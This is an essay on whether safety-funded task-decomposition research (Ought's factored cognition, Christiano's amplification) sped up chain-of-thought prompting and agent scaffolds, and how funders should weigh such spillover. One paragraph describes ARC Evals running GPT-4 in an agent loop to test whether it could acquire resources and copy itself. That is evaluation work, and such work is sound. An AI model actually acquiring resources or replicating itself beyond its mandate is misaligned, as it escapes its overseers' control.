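# Did research on breaking problems into subquestions mainly advance AI capabilities, and how should funders count that?

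## What is task-decomposition research, and what would count as spillover?

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller questions or steps, answering them separately and combining the answers. Computer scientists built text-processing programs this way long before today's language models. Around 2018, some researchers and funders took up the idea because they worried that people would lose control of advanced AI and hoped that decomposition would let people keep checking its reasoning. Many of the same methods now make AI systems more capable, so funders face the question of whether money meant for safety mostly sped up AI progress.

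### Factored cognition and its safety motive

Factored cognition is the research programme that tests whether hard thinking can be done through many small subtasks, each understandable without the rest. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the small nonprofit Ought, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question that is too big for you. You may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each, which adds up to 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the next layer adds another 2,500 hours, though nobody works for more than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a tree of copies could accomplish, and which tasks would stay out of reach however large it grew.

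The safety motive is to help people oversee AI work that is too complex to check as a whole. If an AI system proposes an economic policy or a security plan for a large computer network, no single person can judge the whole proposal, and the results may take years to appear. Outcome-based training, which scores a system only on its final result, then tends to reward proposals that look good to the judge. A person might still be able to oversee the work if each step were small enough to check. Judging or training a system on its individual steps is called process supervision. Ought, in its tutorial on the subject, treats factored cognition as a prerequisite because a supervisor needs explicit steps to supervise.

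This hope rests on two assumptions, neither of them obvious. The first is that hard thinking can be split into such pieces. A student who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook draws on concepts built up over weeks, and it is unclear what would replace those concepts for a crowd of workers who each have fifteen minutes. The second is that a chain of steps that each look reasonable won't lead to a bad result.

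Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, built the same structure into a training method called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, has copies of the model answer them, and combines the replies into a final answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the expert splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The model is then trained to give the expert's final answer directly. At first its replies are noise, so it can learn only from questions the expert answers alone. Once it can answer those, the expert can use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, so the expert and model together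 stay slightly ahead of the model alone. The finished model answers in one step, by whatever internal process it has learned, so the safety benefit has to come from a better training signal rather than from visible steps. The 2018 experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and replaced the human with a hand-written algorithm, so they did not test whether people can break down real tasks.

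Ought set out to study that human side. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded it as a nonprofit that would use machine learning to help people think. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was an early backer. Ought later turned to language models and built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them. In August 2022, Ought had ten staff and described Elicit's architecture as an implementation of factored cognition.

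### One question, taken apart

Reviewers of clinical trials often need to know whether a trial used a placebo, because comparison with a placebo is usually stronger evidence than comparison with no treatment. Ought used this as its stock example. It split "Was there a placebo in this trial?" into "Which paragraphs concern placebos?" and then a yes-or-no question about whether each paragraph states that there was one. A last step combined the answers.

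*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes Ought's experience building this. Elicit's existing program ranked the paragraphs of a paper by relevance and passed only the top one to a language model. It classified 34 of 48 test trials correctly. All 14 errors were on trials that did have a placebo, and in ten of them the chosen paragraph contained no sign of it. Because the problem was the choice of paragraph, the team stopped relying on the ranking and asked the yes-or-no question about every paragraph.

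Their worked example is a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. The new program handles it like this:

1. It takes each paragraph alone and asks the model whether, going by that paragraph, the trial used a placebo.
2. One paragraph describes a placebo made from the liquid base of the drug, in bottles labelled identically to the real thing. The model answers "yes". For another paragraph it answers "unclear".
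3. A fixed rule combines the answers. If any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, the result is "no". Failing that, a single "yes" is enough for "yes". If no paragraph gives a definite answer, the result is "no".

The result, "yes", is correct, but the record of the run contains a mistake. A parallel branch of the program listed the groups in the trial and checked whether participants could tell which group they were in. The model answered that they could, although the bottles were identical, and that branch returned "unclear". The final step kept the "yes" because "unclear" did not contradict it. This illustrates the argument for checkable steps, because someone who saw only the final answer would not have learned of the error.

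The new program classified 47 of the 48 trials correctly, up from 34, but this is weak evidence of a large gain in capability because a crude search for keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 45. Decomposition had a clearer benefit on the harder task of describing the placebo, where accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, compared with 10% for the keyword search, though only 20 trials went into that comparison. Reppert and colleagues attribute most of their gains across the project to helping the model use long documents. The model could handle only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, including both prompt and reply, and many papers are longer than that.

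### Who chooses the steps

Ought's placebo program is a fixed pipeline: a developer decides in advance which model calls happen and in what order. Two other designs matter at least as much for the question of spillover. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A language-model agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. (Some evaluators call the scaffold a harness.)

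| Design | Who chooses the steps | Where the intermediate text lives | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model, as it writes | In one continuous output, ahead of the answer | Anyone who receives the full output |
| Fixed pipeline | The developer, in advance | In separate model calls, with a program carrying text between them | Anyone with the record of calls, one step at a time |
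| Agent loop | The model, after seeing each result | In a growing transcript, plus any files or memory the scaffold keeps | Whoever holds the logs and has time to read them |

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models write out their working when a few worked solutions are placed before the question. In one example, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model said 27 when it answered directly, but correctly said 9 when it wrote out its working first.

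On average, the written reasoning seems to help produce the answer. When Wei and colleagues had the model answer first and reason afterwards, the gain from reasoning disappeared, and replacing the reasoning with a string of dots did not help either. This is less clear for any particular answer because, as Reppert and colleagues point out, nobody can verify that the reasoning was necessary for the conclusion.

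A pipeline can remove some of that doubt if one call writes the reasoning and a second call sees that text but nothing else it could use to solve the task. The answer then has to depend on the text. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that models gave a much more faithful account of their reasoning when they answered simple subquestions in separate contexts than when they used a chain of thought, and that they kept some of the performance gain from chain of thought.

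In an agent loop, the model chooses the steps instead of the developer. It picks an action, such as a search or a piece of code to run, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model then picks the next action, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or hits a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between "workflows" that follow predefined code and "agents" that direct their own process. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. I think agents are also clearly harder to supervise in Ought's sense, because a checker has no predefined plan to compare each step against.

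These designs overlap. In one arrangement that Anthropic describes, a central model splits a task and hands the pieces to worker models, which is the structure of factored cognition with a model as the manager. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for flexibility and fixed chains of calls for accuracy, and human oversight is not the reason for either recommendation. Reppert and colleagues expected that models would eventually write the decompositions. A system's structure is therefore a poor guide to whether it makes anything safer, which depends on whether a person or a trustworthy program checks the pieces.

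### Three claims about spillover

Capability spillover is an increase in general AI capability that results from work funded to make AI safer. Because the increase must be general, a better placebo detector hardly counts, but a method that other developers can reuse across many tasks does.

The capability gain in this field was always at least partly intended. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a training signal on tasks too hard for people to judge: machine-learning systems could then perform new tasks, and better-specified goals might be vital to building beneficial AI. Soon after the products appeared, at Ought's public question-and-answer session in August 2022, one participant suggested that an AI able to plan its way through vague, complicated problems was exactly what people were afraid of. Ought replied that the danger lay in having such planning ability without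 knowing how to direct it towards aligned thinking, and that its work aimed to avoid that outcome.

Arguments of this sort often merge three claims:

1. Decomposition techniques raise AI capability.
2. Safety-funded work caused those techniques to arrive earlier.
3. Their earlier arrival did harm.

A grant did damage by this route only if all three hold, and each needs its own evidence.

Researchers can test whether the techniques raise capability by having the same model answer the same questions with and without them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chain of thought raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 16% to 47%. That result applies only to the model tested. A newer model may need the technique less or use it better, so the comparison has to be repeated as models change.

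To assign credit, a funder needs to know the counterfactual contribution, meaning the part of a result that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the work in question. Benchmark scores can't establish this. The relevant evidence is historical and includes publication dates, citations, the testimony of the people involved, and what other groups were doing at the time. For example, Reppert and colleagues list a sample of 35 earlier papers and tools, of which 31 are from 2022 and only one is Ought's. In a field that crowded, removing one team may barely change when a technique appears. But some of the other teams may have picked up the idea from earlier safety-funded work, and a count of papers cannot rule that out.

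Even if safety funding brought a capability forward, it may have done little harm. That depends largely on what people would have done with the extra time and whether later progress slows to compensate. Clawback is the share of time lost to faster progress now that is regained through slower progress later. In a hypothetical case, a technique brings today's systems forward by twelve months, but developers then run out of easy improvements sooner, so dangerous systems arrive only three months earlier. Nine of the twelve months are regained, a clawback of 75%. Benchmarks and citation records aren't enough to estimate clawback, because the estimate also requires a judgment about how AI progress responds to an early push and which months matter most for safety.

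## Did it bring chain-of-thought prompting forward?

Safety-funded research probably did little to bring chain-of-thought prompting forward. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and hobbyists got it to reason in steps within about two months. The two Google papers that made the method famous build on other lines of work. The main doubt is about conversations inside OpenAI, for which the only evidence is one participant's account.

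### Four tests of influence

Four tests help to show whether one body of work brought another forward:

1. Who was first? Research can only influence what comes after it.
2. Who cites whom? A citation shows that the later authors knew of the earlier work, though not that they needed it.
3. Did people or code move across? Ideas often travel with a new colleague, a shared co-author or a borrowed program, and these may leave no trace in a reference list.
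4. How soon would others have got there? This test turns an influence into an amount of time.

People often rely too much on the first test. An early paper can go unread, and two groups can draw on the same older source. For example, teachers have long told pupils to show their working, so two researchers who remember that advice might each ask a language model to write out its steps, years apart, even if the second has never heard of the first.

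The fourth test matters most to a funder. Suppose a Google engineer took the idea from one of Ought's posts, but a colleague would have tried the same prompt a month later. The post would have influenced the work, but it would have brought chain-of-thought prompting forward by only a month.

### From early proposals to a standard technique

On a narrow reading, Christiano was first. By his own later account, he wrote a post in 2015 that described agents built from language models in much the form that seems most plausible today. In 2016, two years before OpenAI's first GPT model, he described a training scheme in which models would solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and splitting up tasks.

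On a broader reading, Christiano was not first. Wei and colleagues trace the use of intermediate steps in program execution back to at least 2014, and they credit Ling and colleagues (2017) with pioneering the use of explanations in ordinary language to solve math word problems. Christiano's two posts also predate the funding for factored cognition, which began around 2018, so even if they directly influenced a prompting paper, that would not by itself show that the grants had any effect.

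The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to July 2020, among people with early access to GPT-3 and players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on it. GPT-3 failed at most multiplication problems when users asked only for the answer. They found that it could solve them if they wrote a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem step by step.

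Gwern suggests that writing out the steps helps because each one is then easier to get right. This can make a large difference when one mistake ruins everything after it. A model that gets each step right with probability *P* gets all *n* steps right with probability *P*ⁿ, so it solves a five-step problem about 59% of the time at 90% per step, and 95% of the time at 99%. Small models gain little because they still make too many mistakes per step.

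Researchers at Google came to the same idea through work on computer code. Earlier work there had found that language models were bad at predicting a program's output, even when they could write a correct program for the same task. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to the model having to answer in one pass, with a fixed amount of computation however hard the problem. They let the model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" first. To add 29 and 57, for example, it writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and then answers 86.

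Nye and colleagues mostly trained models to write out intermediate steps, but they also tried it with prompts alone. With four worked examples in the prompt, a large model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. A smaller model that they trained on the task improved from 31.8% to 50.7%. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits them with proposing the scratchpad.

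Chain-of-thought prompting needed no extra training and extended the idea from arithmetic and code to anything that people can reason about in words. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's largest model, PaLM, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, the set of word problems described earlier. Wei and colleagues found gains only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more. On the same test, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score of a GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.4%.

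Three methods from later in 2022 made the splitting more explicit:

- Least-to-most prompting (Zhou and colleagues) has the model list easier subproblems and solve them in order, using each answer in the next.
- Decomposed prompting (Khot and colleagues) hands subtasks to specialised handlers.
- Self-ask (Press and colleagues) has the model write and answer its own follow-up questions.

Press and colleagues also measured the need for such help. They found that models got about 40% of questions wrong even after answering every subquestion correctly, according to Reppert and colleagues. Chain of thought reduced these errors, and follow-up questions reduced them further.

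Developers have since built the technique into the models. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), every large reasoning model learns to produce a chain of thought in training. Nye and colleagues had already proposed a version of this in 2021, when they suggested rewarding a model for correct answers so that it would learn to use the scratchpad by itself.

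### What the two Google papers build on

Neither Google paper cites anything by Ought or any of Christiano's writing on amplification. The scratchpad paper draws on research into neural networks that learn algorithms, run programs, or spend more computation on harder inputs. At least six of its twelve authors had also worked on the earlier study of models and code, so the paper looks like the team's next attempt at a problem they had found on their own.

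Wei and colleagues name three main predecessors: Ling's written explanations, the scratchpad, and a 2021 paper in which OpenAI researchers trained a model on a larger collection of worked solutions. They cite one paper that Christiano helped write, but it is about training models to follow instructions with human feedback, not about decomposition. The cited work closest to Ought's pipelines comes from human–computer interaction researchers, who chained model calls and reported better results in a study with 20 people.

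Outside researchers have described the same origins. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* presents scratchpad and chain-of-thought prompting as a combination of two earlier ideas: putting a few examples in the prompt, and Ling's written explanations.

The motives also differed. Ought did the work because it wanted steps that a person could check, while Wei and colleagues wanted models to get multi-step problems right. They list insight into the model's behaviour among the benefits of chain-of-thought prompting, but when they compare the method with research on explanations, they write that "interpretability is just a side effect".

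Ideas may have passed between the two fields through a 2020 paper by Perez and colleagues on unsupervised question decomposition, in which a model learns to split hard questions into simpler ones without human-written examples. The method is similar in form to factored cognition, and the paper appeared in the mainstream literature on question answering before either Google paper. But neither Google paper cites it, and Reppert and colleagues leave it out of their sample of earlier work. If the paper did spread ideas from factored cognition, they more likely reached research on "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts.

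That literature includes self-ask and decomposed prompting, which both resemble Ought's work much more closely than chain of thought does. Ought may have influenced one or both of them, but that would not change the conclusion about chain-of-thought prompting, which came before them. Ought also did not claim to have invented multi-step pipelines, which Reppert and colleagues call a long-time staple of the field.

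The overlap in people also points to Google. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both the scratchpad paper and the chain-of-thought paper, in which Wei and colleagues thank four other scratchpad authors for discussions. Neither paper lists Christiano or anyone who co-wrote Ought's 2023 paper among its authors or in its acknowledgments. The method is only a way of writing prompts, so there was hardly any code to borrow.

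The missing citations are only limited evidence that work on amplification didn't influence the Google papers, because academics mostly cite other academics and much of the early writing on amplification appeared in blog posts. Gwern reports that in 2020 GPT-3 enthusiasts widely discussed the AI Dungeon players' discovery of the technique, yet neither Google paper credits the players. The Google researchers may not have heard of the discovery and found the technique independently, or they may have known of it and not cited it, in which case they could have left out Ought in the same way.

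The citations therefore can't rule out that safety-funded work influenced the Google papers through a conversation, a talk or a half-remembered post. They do show that the Google papers built on a separate line of earlier papers, with some authors in common, which is enough to explain them without that influence. Someone who thinks safety-funded work was decisive needs to identify a specific contact.

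### Christiano's claim of independent discovery

Christiano argued in 2023 that innovations like chain of thought depend less on any one group than people tend to think. He said the technique had appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and people inside OpenAI had discussed it before the company trained the model. He thought it did not spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well.

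The dates fit. Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (July 2020) dates GPT-3's publication to May 2020, and Gwern dates the first step-by-step prompts to July, roughly two months after the paper.

The evidence for several independent discoveries is weaker. Gwern describes a single discovery that enthusiasts talked about widely, so some of the early examples may have been copied from it. He also says that others later rediscovered the technique, first the open-source research group EleutherAI and then several academic groups, but he gives no dates.

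At least one early GPT-3 user seems to have drawn on the safety literature. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a user of AI Dungeon asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers recursively, got it to suggest steps, and then ran separate copies of the model for the parts. One copy returned the first number in the list and another kept the running total. The post uses Christiano's terms "Factoring" and "Amplification" as headings, and its author called the idea "un-original" but knew of no earlier implementation.

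This is the clearest link between the safety programme and early prompting, but it is weak evidence. The user was passing results between separate model calls, which is closer to Ought's pipelines than to a single chain of thought. The model also made mistakes on larger sums, and another user who pasted in the opening question got little more than a suggestion to call a function named "recursive_sum". These failures fit Christiano's remark that the technique did not yet work very well.

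His statement about OpenAI is harder to use because it could support either side. If OpenAI's researchers were discussing chain of thought before GPT-3 existed, then outsiders were not the only people who could have found it. But Christiano had worked at OpenAI himself, so his safety research may have started the discussions, which would make them an example of its influence. They could also have encouraged OpenAI's later work on worked solutions, which Wei and colleagues built on. None of the public documents described here shows that this happened, and settling it would take dated notes or testimony from other staff.

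Christiano also has a stake in the answer, because he originated the research programme he is assessing, and it bears less blame for speeding up AI if chain of thought was bound to appear anyway. But he had less reason than most to play down its influence, since he was tentatively positive about progress on language-model agents and took some pride in having foreseen them. Someone else also supports his two-month figure, which is the easiest part of his claim to check.

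Gwern and Christiano seem to disagree about whether anyone predicted the technique. Gwern says nobody did, and that users found it by experiment after the release. Both accounts could be largely right. Christiano had described models that would learn from human feedback to reason in steps. It was a further surprise that a model trained only to continue text would reason in steps when a player set up the right conversation.

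### How soon others would have got there

Chain-of-thought prompting needs a very large model to work, so it could not have arrived much before GPT-3. Users found it within about two months of GPT-3's release. Safety research can therefore hardly have brought the *discovery* forward by more than a few weeks, unless those users got the idea from it, which only the one post suggests.

Wide adoption took longer. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and treats the gap as a warning that people may not know what a model can do when its developer releases it. In principle, a safety group could have shortened that gap by publishing a convincing demonstration in the summer of 2020, but as far as the published record shows, the demonstrations that convinced the field came from Google.

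The demonstration also didn't need much ingenuity by then. Wei and colleagues tested whether their carefully written examples were necessary by replacing them with randomly chosen GSM8K solutions written by crowd workers. Google's LaMDA model scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary prompts, 14.3% with the researchers' examples, and between 12.6% and 12.7% with three different random sets of the crowd workers' solutions. Anyone with access to a large enough model who pasted eight of those solutions into a prompt would have seen most of the effect.

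Some people worried about AI risk think the delay before chain-of-thought prompting became public mattered. They argue that the technique stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that capabilities rose once it was public because labs began training models to reason this way. Sceptics reply that it spread when models became good enough to use it, and that anyone would try writing out the steps of a mathematics problem. The delay was about a year and a half, judging by the dates, rather than a few years. The results for small models favour the sceptics, although GPT-3 was already large enough in 2020 for some users to get the technique to work.

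Even if the first group is right, the speedup came from publicity, mainly by researchers at Google who wanted better answers. On the present evidence, a funder should estimate that safety-funded decomposition research brought chain-of-thought prompting forward by somewhere between nothing and a few weeks. Proof that the idea reached OpenAI's engineers through Christiano's safety work, and that they acted on it, would be a good reason to raise that estimate.

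## Did it bring agent scaffolds forward?

Ought's tools probably brought agent scaffolds forward by a few weeks at most. Some of its code did reach users of LangChain, which became the most popular toolkit for building such software, but that code was a display for finding errors. Safety researchers at OpenAI were more likely to have sped up the development of scaffolds, because in 2021 they published a model that could browse the web. They were probably no more than a few months ahead of other groups, though.

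### What Ought released

In autumn 2022 Ought released a Python library and a tutorial for developers who wanted to combine many model calls. The library, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), records the model calls in a program and displays them in a browser. The tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, explains how to write such programs. Ought (2022) said it wanted to advance process supervision, and invited others to contribute.

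A developer marks the functions to record, runs the program and sees the calls as a tree. Selecting a call shows the model's reply and the prompt, with the parts the program filled in shown in colour. If the final answer is wrong, the developer can follow the tree down to the call that caused the error. According to Reppert and colleagues, the display works for runs of hundreds to thousands of calls.

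The Primer's main example is recursive question answering. The program prompts the model for subquestions, answers each one, generating further subquestions if necessary, and puts the answers into the prompt for the original question. Other chapters cover debate, in which two model players take turns arguing, and verification, in which extra model calls check an answer or a reasoning step.

ICE's documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *Interactive Composition Explorer*, calls a decomposition a "recipe". A recipe is sound if a person who did each step well, in isolation, would get a good overall answer. People, models or a mixture of the two can carry out the same recipe. The documentation's "agents" are much narrower than today's agents and close to the opposite of a modern agent loop. An ICE agent does one small subtask, keeps no memory between subtasks and has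 no information about the recipe that called it.

### How the dates compare

Ought announced both releases on 28 September 2022 in *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models*. LangChain, a Python package for connecting model calls to each other and to outside tools, followed on 24 October (LangChain, 2023). Latent Space reports that the first version of LangChain took only a few days to build and launch.

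The table compares these releases with Dust, another toolkit for chaining model calls, and with three well-known steps towards today's agents. ReAct is a prompting method that has a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searches. AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that had a model write its own list of tasks and work through it. Stars are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, so they measure interest better than use.

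| Release | Date | Public measure of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | Repository opened 19 August 2022 | 1,260 stars by January 2026, per Ecosyste.ms |
| ICE and the Primer | Repository opened 16 September 2022, announcement 28 September | 549 stars for ICE by May 2025, per Ecosyste.ms |
| ReAct | Paper, October 2022 | LangChain names it as background to its launch |
| LangChain | Repository opened 17 October 2022, release 24 October | 94,094 stars by October 2024, per Ecosyste.ms |
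| AutoGPT | Late March 2023 | More than 100,000 stars |
| BabyAGI | Code released in early April 2023 | Roughly 20,000 stars |

ICE came out 26 days before LangChain, but Dust's repository is four weeks older than ICE's. Google had a similar tool even earlier. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), presented at a conference that spring, describes a visual tool for chaining model calls, and the lead author did the work as a Google intern.

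Ought started earlier than its repository dates suggest. By October 2019, months before GPT-3, it was testing whether language models could write the decompositions themselves, and it reported 30% accuracy on a set of complex web questions. This early start gives Ought some claim to influence, but few developers seem to have taken up its software. The blog post *LLM Applications* (2023) listed Dust, LangChain and GPT Index as the open-source frameworks gaining traction that January, but not Ought's ICE.

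Use of the other toolkits has since grown a great deal. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) puts LangChain's downloads at 80 million a month. Dust, now a platform for company agents, has 51,000 users at more than 3,000 companies, according to MLOps Community.

### Where Ought's code went

Ought's influence is clearest in debugging. On 23 January 2023 a developer opened a repository for a tool that adapts ICE's display to LangChain programs. Ecosyste.ms' *LangChain Visualizer* lists 730 stars for it by April 2025, more than ICE itself had. LangChain then added its own display and, in *Tracing*, praised both ICE and the adapted version as earlier work. Makai (2023), in *Tracing*, dates that announcement to 29 January.

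LangChain's developers therefore knew of ICE, and a version of its code reached their users. They would probably have built the display soon anyway, because any developer whose agent gave a wrong answer had trouble finding the cause. An agent may take many steps in an order nobody fixed in advance, and one tool may call another. Chase, who created LangChain, considered failing model calls the biggest problem developers faced, and by summer 2023 his company had a separate product, LangSmith, for inspecting and testing them. The announcement of 29 January also offered a hosted version of the display to a small group of users, which suggests that LangChain had begun work before the adapted tool appeared. ICE had by then been public for four months, so it could still have prompted the idea.

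It is debatable whether this display counts as capability spillover. It helps developers get agents to work, but it also serves Ought's safety aim more directly than anything else in ICE, because it lets a person read the steps.

LangChain credited other people for the software that runs the steps. Its account of its origins cites two research papers, ReAct and self-ask. Chase adds that he met people at meetups who were experimenting with language models, and that he built their common patterns into a package. The example program in the adapted visualizer's documentation runs a LangChain agent whose type is named after ReAct. Neither LangChain account mentions Ought, though LangChain may have picked up some of Ought's influence indirectly if Ought influenced self-ask.

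Dust, by contrast, was co-founded by Stanislas Polu, who had spent three years at OpenAI working on the reasoning abilities of language models, according to TechCrunch. Dust said it aimed to speed up the adoption of language models, because its founders believed people were using only a fraction of what the models could already do. Many other developers shared that motive, which did not depend on safety research.

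### Who else was working on decomposition

Sorting the 35 earlier works in Ought's January 2023 paper gives a rough idea of how much of the field came from safety teams. Reppert and colleagues list no affiliations, and many of the papers have authors from several places. Going by where the lead author did the work, the split is approximately this:

- 21 works come from universities and nonprofit research institutes.
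- Ten come from companies or independent developers. Four of these, including ReAct and PromptChainer, are by students who did the work with Google.
- Four come from teams with a safety motive: Ought's Primer, OpenAI's book summaries and WebGPT (both described below), and a DeepMind comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. Ought had described the DeepMind paper's lead author as very interested in factored cognition.

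Another reader might group a few works differently, but safety teams would still account for only about one in nine. They produced none of the six works that Reppert and colleagues class as tools. The field would still have been large and active in 2022 without safety teams.

The dates make safety teams look more important, because two of the four works from before 2022 are the OpenAI papers. This may be partly because Ought's staff, who made the list, knew OpenAI's safety research well and left out some older work on question answering. But OpenAI's share of the early work is still a good reason to look at it separately.

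The same paper shows that Ought wanted its tools to spread. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision" on performance unless developers had better infrastructure for composing model calls. Making composed programs more competitive was therefore part of the safety plan. If ICE had become as popular as LangChain, Ought would have intended most of its effect on capabilities.

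### Safety teams inside companies

OpenAI's paper on summarising books, published in September 2021 and co-written by Christiano, is the closest match to factored cognition from any large company. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book.

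Developers still use this structure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a program for summarising a large codebase. If the text fits into one model call, the program summarises it directly; otherwise it splits the text and calls itself on the parts. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because in 2021 a model could read only a few pages at once, so anyone who wanted to summarise a book had to split it up and combine the results somehow.

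WebGPT, from December 2021, is the stronger candidate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, opening pages and collecting quotations that human judges could use to check its answers. The model chose each action after seeing the result of the last one, which is the basic loop of a modern agent. It did not split questions into isolated subtasks, so it arguably isn't factored cognition.

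Other developers noticed WebGPT. The ReAct paper discusses it as earlier work on using language models to make decisions, and criticises its reliance on expensive human feedback. On 31 October 2022 a demonstration built with Dust imitated it by searching Google, summarising the first three results and compiling an answer with references. WebGPT had used 6,000 human demonstrations, whereas the Dust program needed two worked examples in a prompt. Its maker had not yet compared the two on the same benchmarks, but a rough imitation had clearly become easy to build within a year.

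ReAct appeared ten months after WebGPT, so WebGPT could have brought agent scaffolds forward by about ten months at most. The real figure is probably much lower because other companies were already connecting language models to search. Google's LaMDA paper, published only a month after WebGPT, described a model that could consult a search tool, a calculator and a translator. A few months seems a reasonable upper estimate, and zero is possible.

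Funders bear less responsibility for this work than for Ought's, because OpenAI employed the researchers and paid for the computing.

ARC Evals, a team at Christiano's nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is a different case because it built agents to test for danger. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team checked whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. It ran GPT-4 in a loop where it could run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. OpenAI described this setup in the documents released with the model, and AutoGPT appeared about two weeks later.

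GPT-4's release is a simpler explanation for the suggestive timing than ARC Evals' tests. The model was much better than its predecessors, and developers could get access to it from mid-March. By then ReAct had been public for five months and LangChain already offered agents. BabyAGI's creator, Yohei Nakajima, named GPT-4 and LangChain among its components. To show that ARC Evals sped up agent scaffolds, someone would need to find a developer who took the idea from its tests.

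### An older ancestry

Two agent papers from 2026 trace task decomposition to research that is decades older than factored cognition. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, name these predecessors among others:

- The "test-operate-test-exit" model of behaviour (1960) describes action as a loop. A person hammering a nail checks whether it is flush, strikes it if it isn't, and checks again. Larger goals contain smaller loops of the same kind.
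- Hierarchical task analysis (1967) describes a job as a tree of goals and subgoals.
- Soar (1987) is a general design for problem-solving programs. When such a program gets stuck, it automatically sets up a subgoal to resolve the difficulty.
- Hierarchical task network planning uses hand-written methods to break a task down until a program can carry out every piece.

Ritchie and colleagues use these ideas to describe how a trained model behaves. They reconstructed one successful office task from a record of 42 tool calls and found 53 goals nested up to ten levels deep.

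Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* that existing agents already follow designs from cognitive science and classical AI, and that developers should borrow more of them. One of their examples is a planner whose designers modelled it on the human prefrontal cortex. Its six modules include one that splits up the task and one that watches for errors.

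Engineers had also long built language software as multi-step pipelines, and they could replace some of the steps with model calls without any new theory of reasoning.

These family trees have the same weakness as claims on behalf of Ought, because two designs can look alike without one having influenced the other. Liu and colleagues themselves say that people who build agents often rely on intuition, manual design or even luck. A developer who wrote an agent in 2022 may have read about neither Soar nor amplification. The older research does show that splitting goals into subgoals was a standard idea in computing long before 2018, so safety researchers could at most have contributed a particular way of applying it to language models.

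### Recursive models and a million-step run

Two systems from late 2025 look much more like factored cognition than LangChain does, so they are a good test of whether factored cognition's influence appeared later.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, wanted models to handle texts far longer than they can read at once. Their scaffold works as follows:

1. It stores the whole text as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words.
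2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and cut it into pieces.
3. That code can call the model again on each piece, including inside a loop, so a few lines of code can start thousands of calls.
4. The code stores the replies in further variables and combines them. The loop ends when the model sets a variable that holds the final answer.

This is close to Ought's tree of copies, except that a model decides how to split the work. The trees are usually shallow because, by default, the copies answer directly and cannot create copies of their own. Zhang and colleagues also tried deeper trees, which helped a lot on a task comparing many pairs of items but made little consistent difference elsewhere. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, reports that deeper recursion led the models to make redundant calls, greatly increasing the time and text used.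 Ought's question about what an arbitrarily large tree could accomplish therefore remains mostly open.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took decomposition further in a different direction. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call chose one move and saw only the information needed for it.

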